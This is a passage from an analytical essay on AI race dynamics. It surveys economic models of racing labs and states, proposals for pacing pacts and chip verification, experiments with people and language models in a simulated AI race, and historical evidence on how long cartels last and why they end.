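where κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arrival dates and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Discounting contributes 0.0025. Another 0.005 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality: one of three labs that slows down removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove together. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

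How much of the extra risk the contest accounts for depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Gan also acknowledges that the contest has a large part in the formula partly because he chose its strength to produce the assumed race.

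Restraint by one lab achieves little. If one of the three slows its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if all three followed the rule. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Open source has the opposite effect in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the hazard on a shared frontier. Both reasons for racing would disappear, and the labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan stresses that this is an ideal case. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and their publications also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

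Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's set-up, in which the labs choose their research shares and the Accord does not limit them. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, so audits that led to more safety work could do a lot of good without changing the pace. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%. The model cannot show whether the Accord's audits will work.

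The calibration fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes the labs settle on a research share of 50%. They would still race, however. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, a 12-month takeoff makes them race at the maximum of 95%.

The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past 50% without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. He reasonably argues that the probability for an unrestrained takeoff should be higher than estimates that do not assume one. But someone who thinks 10% is right even for a full-speed takeoff cannot use the model to show that the prize drives the race.

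### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms still race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

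Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm may join a race even when its expected payoff is negative, because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −20, and its rivals will cause one with a probability of 40% if it stays out. Staying out is then worth −8. If joining leaves that probability unchanged and gives the firm a one-in-five chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, joining is worth −6.8. Joining is still better than staying out if it raises the probability of catastrophe to 45%. A chief executive could therefore sincerely call for regulation while spending billions on the race.

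The effect of government limits on chips or other resources also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but below the critical number it can also make AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work. A limit on computing power might therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. In their model, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. His three-lab case lies exactly on the boundary between these two responses.

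### Leaders and laggards among states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or observe a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and in a catastrophe both states lose C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

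Let P be a state's chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, and let σ measure uncertainty about the technology. A state keeps a pause that its rival is also keeping if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − P) − 1.

A similar but stricter condition applies if the rival is racing. For a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1, the two conditions give these minimum values of C.

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
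|---|---|---|
| One of two equals (P = 50%) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader (P = 90%) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Laggard (P = 10%) | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two equal states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

With a clear leader, the laggard decides whether there is a moratorium. If C is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. If C is above 3.7, both pause. Reducing the prize W from 1 to 0.7 lets two equal states sustain a mutual pause at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

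Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than critics think. Their evidence of open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes shows growing concern, but not that any government's estimate of C is above the threshold. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium. In the paper's model, each state chooses only once, so neither can punish a rival that breaks the moratorium.

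Root (2026) reaches a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND. Root models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so in equilibrium both do. Repeated play worsens the rivalry in this model, whereas in cartel theory it helps to sustain restraint. New weapons from an AI breakthrough and the option of striking first add to the instability. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous technology.

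### Sabotage and chip inspections as enforcement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would have to expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded, by covertly degrading training runs or physically damaging data centres. If this worked, rivals would punish a defector before it could win and escape punishment.

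A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. For the threat to work, rivals would also have to discover a secret project in time and agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. If they mistook ordinary progress for such a bid, they could start a conflict that the threat was meant to prevent. Deterrence works only if states refrain from sabotage as long as their rivals make no such bid. In Root's basic model they have no reason to refrain, because sabotage benefits them whatever the other side does.

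Hardware-based verification would instead let each side check what the other is doing. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than software. States could register the chips, let inspectors visit data centres, and require chips that keep a secure record of how much computation they perform. Inspectors could then estimate whether any training run had exceeded an agreed size. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this would shorten L.

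But developers could still improve their algorithms under such a limit, and they also use the same chips to serve customers. Records detailed enough to distinguish serving customers from training might expose commercial or military secrets. A state might also keep unregistered chips or tamper with the recording devices.

The checks also have to become stricter over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that can each make secret advances. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other country less time to respond.

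In Gan's model of the three labs, computing power doubles every six months and the pace of research rises with its square root, so after an 18-month pause the same share of a lab's chips could do research about 2.8 times as fast. In one example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Like the 69-month figure, this one depends on the inputs, but the mechanism behind it would affect any pause that allowed the stock of chips to grow.

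### Why the models disagree

The models differ on whether fear of a shared disaster can stop a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can if the hazard is high enough. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) concludes that the race will stop only if developers have to bear the losses from ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability this would take.

These differences arise mainly from how much of the danger a developer can remove by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the most advanced firm, so a firm with a clear lead can remove the danger for a while by holding back. In Gan's model, any one of the three labs can remove at most a third of it. If a developer faces the same danger whether it races or waits, the expected loss doesn't affect its choice, and even a much worse catastrophe would give it no reason to wait. Warnings about AI may therefore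 persuade a leader that controls most of the risk but have no effect on a lab that believes its rivals will cause the disaster anyway.

The models also differ in whether rivals can respond to each other. Gan's labs choose a research share once for the whole takeoff, so nobody can punish a lab that breaks a voluntary pledge, and the pledge cannot hold in his model. Gan acknowledges that letting the labs respond to each other could change his results. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any moment, so pacing can be self-enforcing. The ability to respond also affects the value of openness. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing more about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because teams can use the knowledge only when they decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond can also use it to detect and punish a breach.

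The models also make different assumptions about what a lead is worth. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lead raises profits but never decides the race, because both firms always have the same top speed, so the rival can always respond to a breach by racing. Recursive self-improvement could weaken that response by raising the leader's top speed. Pacing would then be harder to sustain than the cutoffs imply, unless the hazard was high enough to make the leader slow down out of self-interest.

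## Experiments with people and language models

In the models of cartels and races, each player works out its best strategy and follows it. To see what people actually do, researchers have paid volunteers to run simplified companies, and some have recently had language models play the same games.

### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Each person ran a company that competed with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had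 a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it.

The winner then risked losing everything, including the prize. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If both players always chose Safe, each could expect to earn about 59. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. In the two riskier groups, players therefore did much better if both chose Safe. But restraint was fragile even there, because a player could earn more by choosing Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, that player would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing everything, and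 could expect to earn about 99.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues calculated in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) that players chose Safe only 44% of the time in the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful with the 90% maximum than with the 60% one, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect the choice. Neither prediction came true. They later added the 10% group, whose members did choose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

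The lack of any difference between 60% and 90% risk is hard to reconcile with theory. Pham and colleagues reconstructed a model of this game in which successful strategies spread through a population. In the model, Unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% as the risk rises from 60% to 90%. People's decisions may likewise not show the sharp cutoffs found in models of AI races.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled after the rival chose it. Such reciprocity can keep two careful players restrained, but it can also spread one player's recklessness to the other.

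The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting the patterns as cause and effect.

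### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human players. Most of the models are small and cheap, not the strongest their developers offer.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
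| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models also varied much less from game to game than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always with the 10% maximum and almost never with the 90% maximum. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the level of risk, and its rival's previous move was a poor predictor of its next one.

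Prompts that described the company's chief executive as risk-loving rather than risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Language-model forecasts of how AI companies would behave could therefore differ greatly depending on the model or the prompt.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran a comprehension test on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but could work out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same rules.

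Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using only two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as rivals were added, but this is a poor test of the effect of adding rivals because the payoffs changed too. When every company chooses Safe, each earns 1 per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 per round in a race of five.

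### Numbers and talk in experimental markets

Economists have used experimental markets to test the effect of group size more carefully. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones with two to five firms, each of which chose how much to produce. Pairs of firms sometimes colluded, while groups of three tended to produce about as much as theory predicts for firms with no agreement. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some came close to perfect competition.

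Later experiments mostly produced similar results. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Roux and Thöni (2015) replicated the difference between two firms and four. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found that pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant when the players were managers.

Results change when firms can talk. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), 168 students ran firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. In each round, every firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price served all the customers. Firms that tied split the profit. In most markets, the students first played at least 20 rounds without communicating, then at least 20 more in which they could chat online for a minute before setting prices.

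| Firms | Average selling price in silence | Average selling price with chat | Average length of an agreement to charge 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 rounds |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 rounds |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 rounds |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 rounds |

Talking raised prices in all 24 of these markets and helped groups of four the most. Pairs gained less because they already did fairly well without talking, and larger groups found it harder to keep an agreement even when they could talk.

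Promises made in the chat were not binding, so the chat did not change the incentives. Groups of four that could not chat must therefore have failed largely because they could not coordinate. The first firm to raise its price sells nothing until every rival understands the signal and follows, and a firm in a group of four has three rivals, compared with one in a pair.

Talking helped firms collude even where cartel theory predicts that they can't sustain an agreement. In theory, eight firms can sustain collusion only if the probability of another round is at least 0.875. In the experiment, it was 5/6, or about 0.83, after the twentieth round of each phase. The groups of eight still kept their average price at 55, although it fell over time.

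Firms also used the chat to repair agreements. In 19 cases, a firm charged 99 without agreement after everyone had charged 100 in the previous round. In eight of these cases, the price fell no further in the next round. Cheaters apologised, and one offered to let its victim undercut it next time. But too much forgiveness could undermine an agreement. One group of eight charged 100 for twelve rounds until a firm cheated. The others threatened a price war but then forgave the cheater. Over the next three rounds, four different firms cheated, while the rest kept threatening and forgiving. When two firms finally carried out the threat, it was too late to restore the agreement, and the average price for the last seven rounds was 38.

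Talking can help groups cooperate even after the talks end. Fonseca and Normann let six groups of four chat in the first phase but not in the second. In the silent phase, these groups' prices averaged 67, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. Their prices drifted downwards, so the effect might have faded in a longer game. Still, AI labs that have negotiated openly for a while might find it easier to keep restraining themselves after the talks end.

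Prices also depend on what firms can tell each other. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020) found that prices rose only slightly when firms could exchange "hard" information, which others can verify, but substantially when they could exchange "soft" information, such as statements about their plans. This is a reason not to rely on monitoring alone, since firms also need to agree on what they will do next. Sanctions for collusion make such talk harder. In *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, firms that faced sanctions talked less openly about fixing prices, and average prices were lower when they did.

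### A catastrophe with an unknown threshold

In these experiments, no player's recklessness can cause a disaster for everyone. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied that danger with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost each member €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy, but neither was binding.

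In half the groups, the students knew that the threshold was 150. In the other half, they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe. All 20 groups that did not know it suffered catastrophe, and 16 of them had bought so few chips that this was certain whatever number the wheel picked.

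Not knowing the size of the loss did not have the same harmful effect. In half of the groups that knew the threshold, and half of those that didn't, the students knew only that the catastrophe would cost between €10 and €20. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the exact loss avoided the catastrophe.

A known threshold makes each member's contribution decisive. Suppose nine members have bought 15 chips each. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid a loss of €15, so buying them is in that member's own interest. With the unknown threshold, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from this reduction and the usual €0.05, but pays €1 for the chip. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the members face a prisoner's dilemma.

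The students who faced an unknown threshold proposed higher targets than the others and pledged slightly more, about 16 chips each, but then bought only about half of what they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

Reducing uncertainty about the threshold could restore cooperation, but only if the reduction were large enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would shift sharply from success to failure at a certain level of uncertainty, and their experiments strongly supported the prediction. In the game with chips, a member would still want to buy the last chip if the possible thresholds covered a range of 15 chips, but not if they covered 20. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous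 climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they know that a threshold exists, so an uncertain threshold is still better than none.

Real labs do not know where the safety threshold lies, although Fudenberg and Koh assume that they do in their model of pacing. Each lab can sincerely want to avoid disaster, sign a pledge and then do less than it promised, because a month's delay is sure to set the lab back and only slightly lowers the risk. Better estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be might then do little to help a pact last. Research on where the danger begins could help more, if it narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough.

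The comparison with AI is imperfect, however. A leading lab may control much more of the danger than one student in a group of ten, which would give it a stronger reason to hold back. The students also bought their chips only once, so they could not respond to someone who broke a pledge.

A pact could set a known threshold by capping the computing power used for training. But exceeding an arbitrary cap would not itself cause a disaster, so the pact would need some other penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay outside an agreement, like those the Montreal Protocol used to protect the ozone layer.

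### Students in place of boards and governments

The students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment earned an average of £13.71 for about an hour. A lab that broke a pact could gain billions, and a catastrophe could kill its leaders. Higher stakes would increase both the temptation to cheat and the fear of disaster, and an experiment with small payments cannot show which would increase more. A student also decides alone, while a chief executive answers to a board and investors, and a government has to consider voters and its armed forces. Language models are no better as substitutes, because their choices depend heavily on the prompt.

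The games were also short and unusually transparent. After every round of the race and market games, players saw what their rivals had done, so nobody could cheat in secret for months. The firms in Fonseca and Normann's experiment were identical, and none could drive its rivals out for good. Real labs are unequal and can hide their progress, so an agreement among them might be harder to keep than one among students. But labs also have more time to build trust, and they can set up inspections, which the players could not do.

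Comparisons within an experiment are therefore more useful than the exact figures. It is reasonable to expect open talks to help a small group of labs, but not to expect four labs to keep cooperating for 16 rounds of model releases. Fonseca and Normann warn against treating any number of firms as a fixed limit. None of these experiments combined hidden progress, a shared catastrophe and rivals who could negotiate repeatedly, as the members of a pacing pact would have to.

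## How long real cartels last and how they end

Members of real cartels, unlike students in an experiment, have had fortunes at stake, years of dealings with each other and many ways to cheat in secret. The average life of a cartel varies widely from sample to sample. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed studies of cartels and put the average at about five years. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), by the same two economists, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990 and found that they lasted 8.1 years on average.

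| Sample | Average life |
|---|---|
| 28 international cartels of 1920–39, leaving out those that the Second World War cut short | 3.7 years |
| Cartels that the US government prosecuted in 1955–97 | 5.4 years |
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 7.3 years |
| 81 international cartels with convictions since 1990 | 8.1 years (median 7) |
| 40 legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–72 | 10 years |
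| 50 cartel episodes from case studies of 19 industries | 14 years (median 6) |

Some of the variation comes from differences in how studies count cartels. Including the cartels that the war cut short raises the average in the first row from 3.7 years to 8.3. Other differences are probably real. For example, the Japanese export cartels had their government's active support, which may be why they lasted so long.

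### Early failures and long survivors

Cartels can last five years on average even if none of them ends near five years. For example, if five collapse after one year and five last for nine, the average is five years. A government that needed a pact with the same odds to hold for three years would be disappointed half the time. But once the pact had survived its second year, the government could expect it to last seven more.

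Real cartels are similarly split between those that end early and those that last. In the samples that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, about half of the cartels lasted less than five years, while between 12% and 37% lasted more than ten. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, fell apart within eleven months because one major producer would not raise its prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down. The industry alone does not determine how long a cartel lasts, since the shortest cartel in one sample (one year) and the longest (29 years) both sold wheat.

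With a lifespan of five years, cartels may be no more fragile than many ordinary businesses. In one study, about 62% of new American firms closed or left their industry within five years.

Many cartels also break down and form again, which makes their lifetimes hard to measure. Copper producers ran five cartels from 1888 onwards, lasting 2, 4, 6, 4 and 19 years. An economist who treats the gaps between them as price wars within a single cartel will report a much longer duration than one who counts five separate cartels.

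Selection is a more serious problem, because most samples contain only cartels that were legal or that investigators caught, and nobody knows how long undetected cartels last. A cartel that collapses after two months rarely attracts an investigator, so Levenstein and Suslow warn that their 81 cartels probably lasted longer than cartels in general. Prosecution biases the figure in the other direction, since many of these cartels might have continued without it.

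Tougher enforcement can raise the average age of the cartels in a sample for a time. When the risk of conviction rises, the least stable cartels collapse immediately, and investigators then find the more stable ones that remain. The 81 cartels fit this prediction, since those that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998.

Legal cartels often left public records, so researchers can study them without relying on prosecutors. Some of these cartels, however, had government help. Historians tend to choose industries with a long or eventful history of collusion, which helps explain the 14-year average in the case studies. Rivals who discussed a deal but never made one usually leave no record, so the figures are a poor guide to the chance that AI labs will reach an agreement.

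A cartel's long life also doesn't prove that it achieved anything. A British government survey found that firms in some industries had carried out their agreements only in part or not at all. One study of legal Swedish cartels found that they did not raise prices, although another study of the same data found that agreements between competitors did raise them.

### What ends a cartel

The causes of death differ as much between samples as the lifetimes do.

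| Main cause | 71 international cartels, 1920–39 | 50 episodes from case studies | 81 convicted cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or disagreement | 24% | Under 10% cheating, about 25% failed bargaining | 7% (cheating) |
| Entry or growth of outsiders | 16% | Just over a third | 9% |
| War or another outside shock | 42% | 15% (war) | – |
| Action by antitrust authorities | 18% | Just over 10% | 60% |
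| A member confessed to gain amnesty | – | – | 21% |

The last column mostly reflects how Levenstein and Suslow chose the sample. Connor (2011) notes in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* that when cartels were legal, most ended because of wars, quarrels over market shares and similar causes.

Amnesty cases are harder to classify. Since 1993 the United States has offered automatic amnesty to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins. A firm that has decided to cheat may as well confess at the same time, so Levenstein and Suslow group these cases with cartels that collapsed by themselves. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in two chemicals. It confessed to the methionine cartel, which had little effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join, but kept quiet about the methylglucamine cartel, whose two members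 controlled the whole world market.

Cheating ends fewer cartels than Stigler's theory suggests. Members cheated in many cartels that survived. American sugar refiners, for example, usually ignored violations or matched them, without returning to full competition. In the case studies, Levenstein and Suslow found that failed bargaining did much more damage than secret cheating. When costs, demand or the members' relative strength change, the members have to renegotiate a division of the market that everyone once accepted. If they cannot agree on new terms, a price war may break out, even if all of them kept to the old ones.

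New competitors can destroy a cartel quickly. The makers of vitamin B6 had fixed their prices when Chinese producers began to export. The Chinese share of the world market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by 1994 the members had decided to abandon the cartel. High prices had made the market more attractive to newcomers whom the cartel could not control.

War sometimes ended a cartel by removing the threat of punishment. Dow Chemical, an American company, had agreed with a group of German bromine producers to stay out of certain regions. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer retaliate, and Dow began selling in those regions. This resembles the case in the earlier model where a defector has nothing more to fear from its rivals.

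Levenstein and Suslow also estimated which features of the 81 cartels made them more or less likely to collapse without an antitrust investigation. The most important was a compensation scheme, which a third of the cartels had. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from firms that had sold less than theirs. This removed most of the gain from overselling, whether the firm had cheated or had received more orders than expected. In any given year, a cartel with such a scheme was about 85% less likely to collapse than a similar cartel without one.

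An active trade association reduced the risk of collapse by almost 80%, but it more than doubled the risk that the authorities would break up the cartel, probably because it left more evidence. The risk of collapse was more than three times as high if at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. A firm close to bankruptcy gains little from profits it may not survive to collect, so it behaves like a firm with a low discount factor.

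The number of members made no measurable difference to how long cartels lasted. In the simplest theory of price-cutting, each extra firm makes an agreement harder to sustain, and in experiments large groups do worse than small ones. But firms that expect an agreement to fail may never form a cartel, and large groups that do form one often rely on a trade association. Some very small groups may keep prices high without an explicit agreement and so never appear in the data. The result therefore does not show that adding members to an agreement is harmless.

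Cartels that carried out punishments were about four times as likely to collapse as those that didn't in the main estimate, though the difference was smaller in some others. Almost all the cartels threatened punishment, but only 19% carried it out. Punishment may have made collapse more likely, or it may have been a symptom of disputes that would have ended the cartel anyway. It is impossible to tell which from the data, because they record only whether a cartel ever punished a member, not when. The estimates are also based on just 32 collapses.

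Simple comparisons of how long cartels last can mislead, because a cartel may adopt strict controls when its members are especially tempted to cheat. Zhou studied 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. Some of them exchanged sales figures and made transfers between members based on those figures. In a simple comparison, these cartels did not last significantly longer than the others. After Zhou corrected for the fact that cartels choose whether to use this system, the results were consistent with it helping them last longer.

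### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

Economists have studied the Joint Executive Committee more closely than almost any other cartel. Its members were American railroads that carried freight, mainly grain, from Chicago to the east coast. Price-fixing was not yet a federal crime, so the railroads could organise openly. The committee gave each railroad a share of the traffic and collected weekly figures on how much each one carried. A railroad could see from these figures that it was losing business, but it could not tell whether a rival had secretly cut its rates or just had a good week.

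Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used the weekly records to test whether changes in demand and costs could explain how rates moved between 1880 and 1886, or whether the railroads had switched between cooperation and price war. Green and Porter's model predicts such switches when firms cannot tell cheating from bad luck. According to Levenstein and Suslow, studies of these data show fairly conclusively that the switches took place. They count three periods of cooperation, beginning in 1879, which lasted 1.7 years on average and two years at most. The railroads were able to agree again after a breakdown, but they did not find a way to prevent the next one.

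The cause of the price wars is less certain. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared Green and Porter's explanation with a rival theory, in which firms are most tempted to cheat when business is booming. He found some support for Green and Porter. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added data on commodity markets and other transport prices. They concluded that the unstable periods were triggered by unexpected shocks in the commodity markets, not by regular cycles in demand. This also fits the idea that members can cope with changes they all expect but may mistake a surprise for cheating.

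Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railroads for grain only when the lakes were free of ice. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* reports that the number of weeks until the lakes reopened helped explain when the cartel lowered its rates in winter. As the reopening approached, the railroads had fewer weeks of high profits left to protect, and a lower official rate may have reduced the temptation to cheat. Some rate cuts that looked like breakdowns of the cartel may therefore have been sensible adjustments. The arrival of new railroads and unexpected changes in demand also led to lower rates.

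The same history can be read in two opposite ways. If price wars were a punishment that deterred members from cheating, the committee was a working cartel that occasionally had to use them. The economic historian Paul MacAvoy argued instead that it failed because the railroads could not stop each other from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow call it the least stable cartel in their set of case studies, and in their view an actual price war, unlike the threat of one, is rarely a sign of success. Railroads in the South did better, with agreements lasting five years on average. Their lines connected less with each other, so they may have had less direct competition to suppress.

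The railroads ended up under federal regulation rather than in a monopoly or a permanent price war. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate them in 1887. Some historians explain this by the repeated failure of the cartels, arguing that the railroads needed the state's power to achieve what voluntary agreements could not. If they are right, companies that ask for regulation may want someone to enforce the restraint that each of them would otherwise abandon.

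### From cartel to monopoly

Other American industries replaced their cartels with mergers. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned price-fixing between independent firms, but Congress did not pass a law aimed specifically at mergers until the Clayton Act of 1914. Companies that could no longer legally agree on a price could combine and set it as one firm. American manufacturing went through a large wave of mergers between 1895 and 1904.

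The makers of cast-iron pipe are the classic example of a cartel that ended in a merger. Six firms, among them Addyston Pipe and Steel, divided up their markets and rigged their bids to cities. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1898, and by the end of 1899 they were part of a single company. The timing suggests that the ruling pushed them to merge, but one industry is not enough to establish what caused the whole wave of mergers.

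Levenstein and Suslow accept that the law gave firms an incentive to merge, but note that technology and finance were changing at the same time, and regional markets were becoming more connected. Railways and larger factories allowed firms to sell across the country, and bigger capital markets made large mergers easier to finance. Any of these changes could have produced bigger companies even without a ban on cartels.

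Another explanation for the mergers is that the cartels were failing anyway. Naomi Lamoreaux, in a 1985 history of the merger movement, linked the mergers to earlier failed attempts to control prices. If firms merged because their cartels did not work, legalizing cartels would have made little difference, whereas under the legal explanation it would have kept the firms separate. Both explanations could be true of different industries, since the pipe makers colluded until the courts stopped them, while American salt producers' agreements had repeatedly collapsed within a year or two.

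A merger did not guarantee a lasting monopoly either. The largest American sugar company had 92% of the market in 1892 but 25% in 1927, when the top three together had 60%. In distilling, too, newcomers could enter so easily that firms lost customers when they raised prices together. A near-monopoly can therefore become a market of several firms again, although in sugar this took decades.

The British evidence is stronger because it includes a comparison group. Cartels were common and legal in Britain until a 1956 law required firms to register them. The courts then ruled against almost all agreements to fix prices or limit output, and firms abandoned most of them. The economist George Symeonidis compared industries that had registered such agreements with industries that had not. He found that the end of the cartels raised concentration, meaning that fewer firms made a larger share of sales.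 High cartel prices had probably kept weaker firms in business, and stronger competition drove some of them to close or sell out.

Concentration also rose substantially in British industries that did a lot of research. The number of innovations they produced did not change, so the additional competition seems not to have changed the pace of innovation. These results show that banning an agreement between rivals can leave fewer rivals, especially where the law is more lenient toward mergers than cartels. They do not show that a single firm took over.

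### How frontier AI compares

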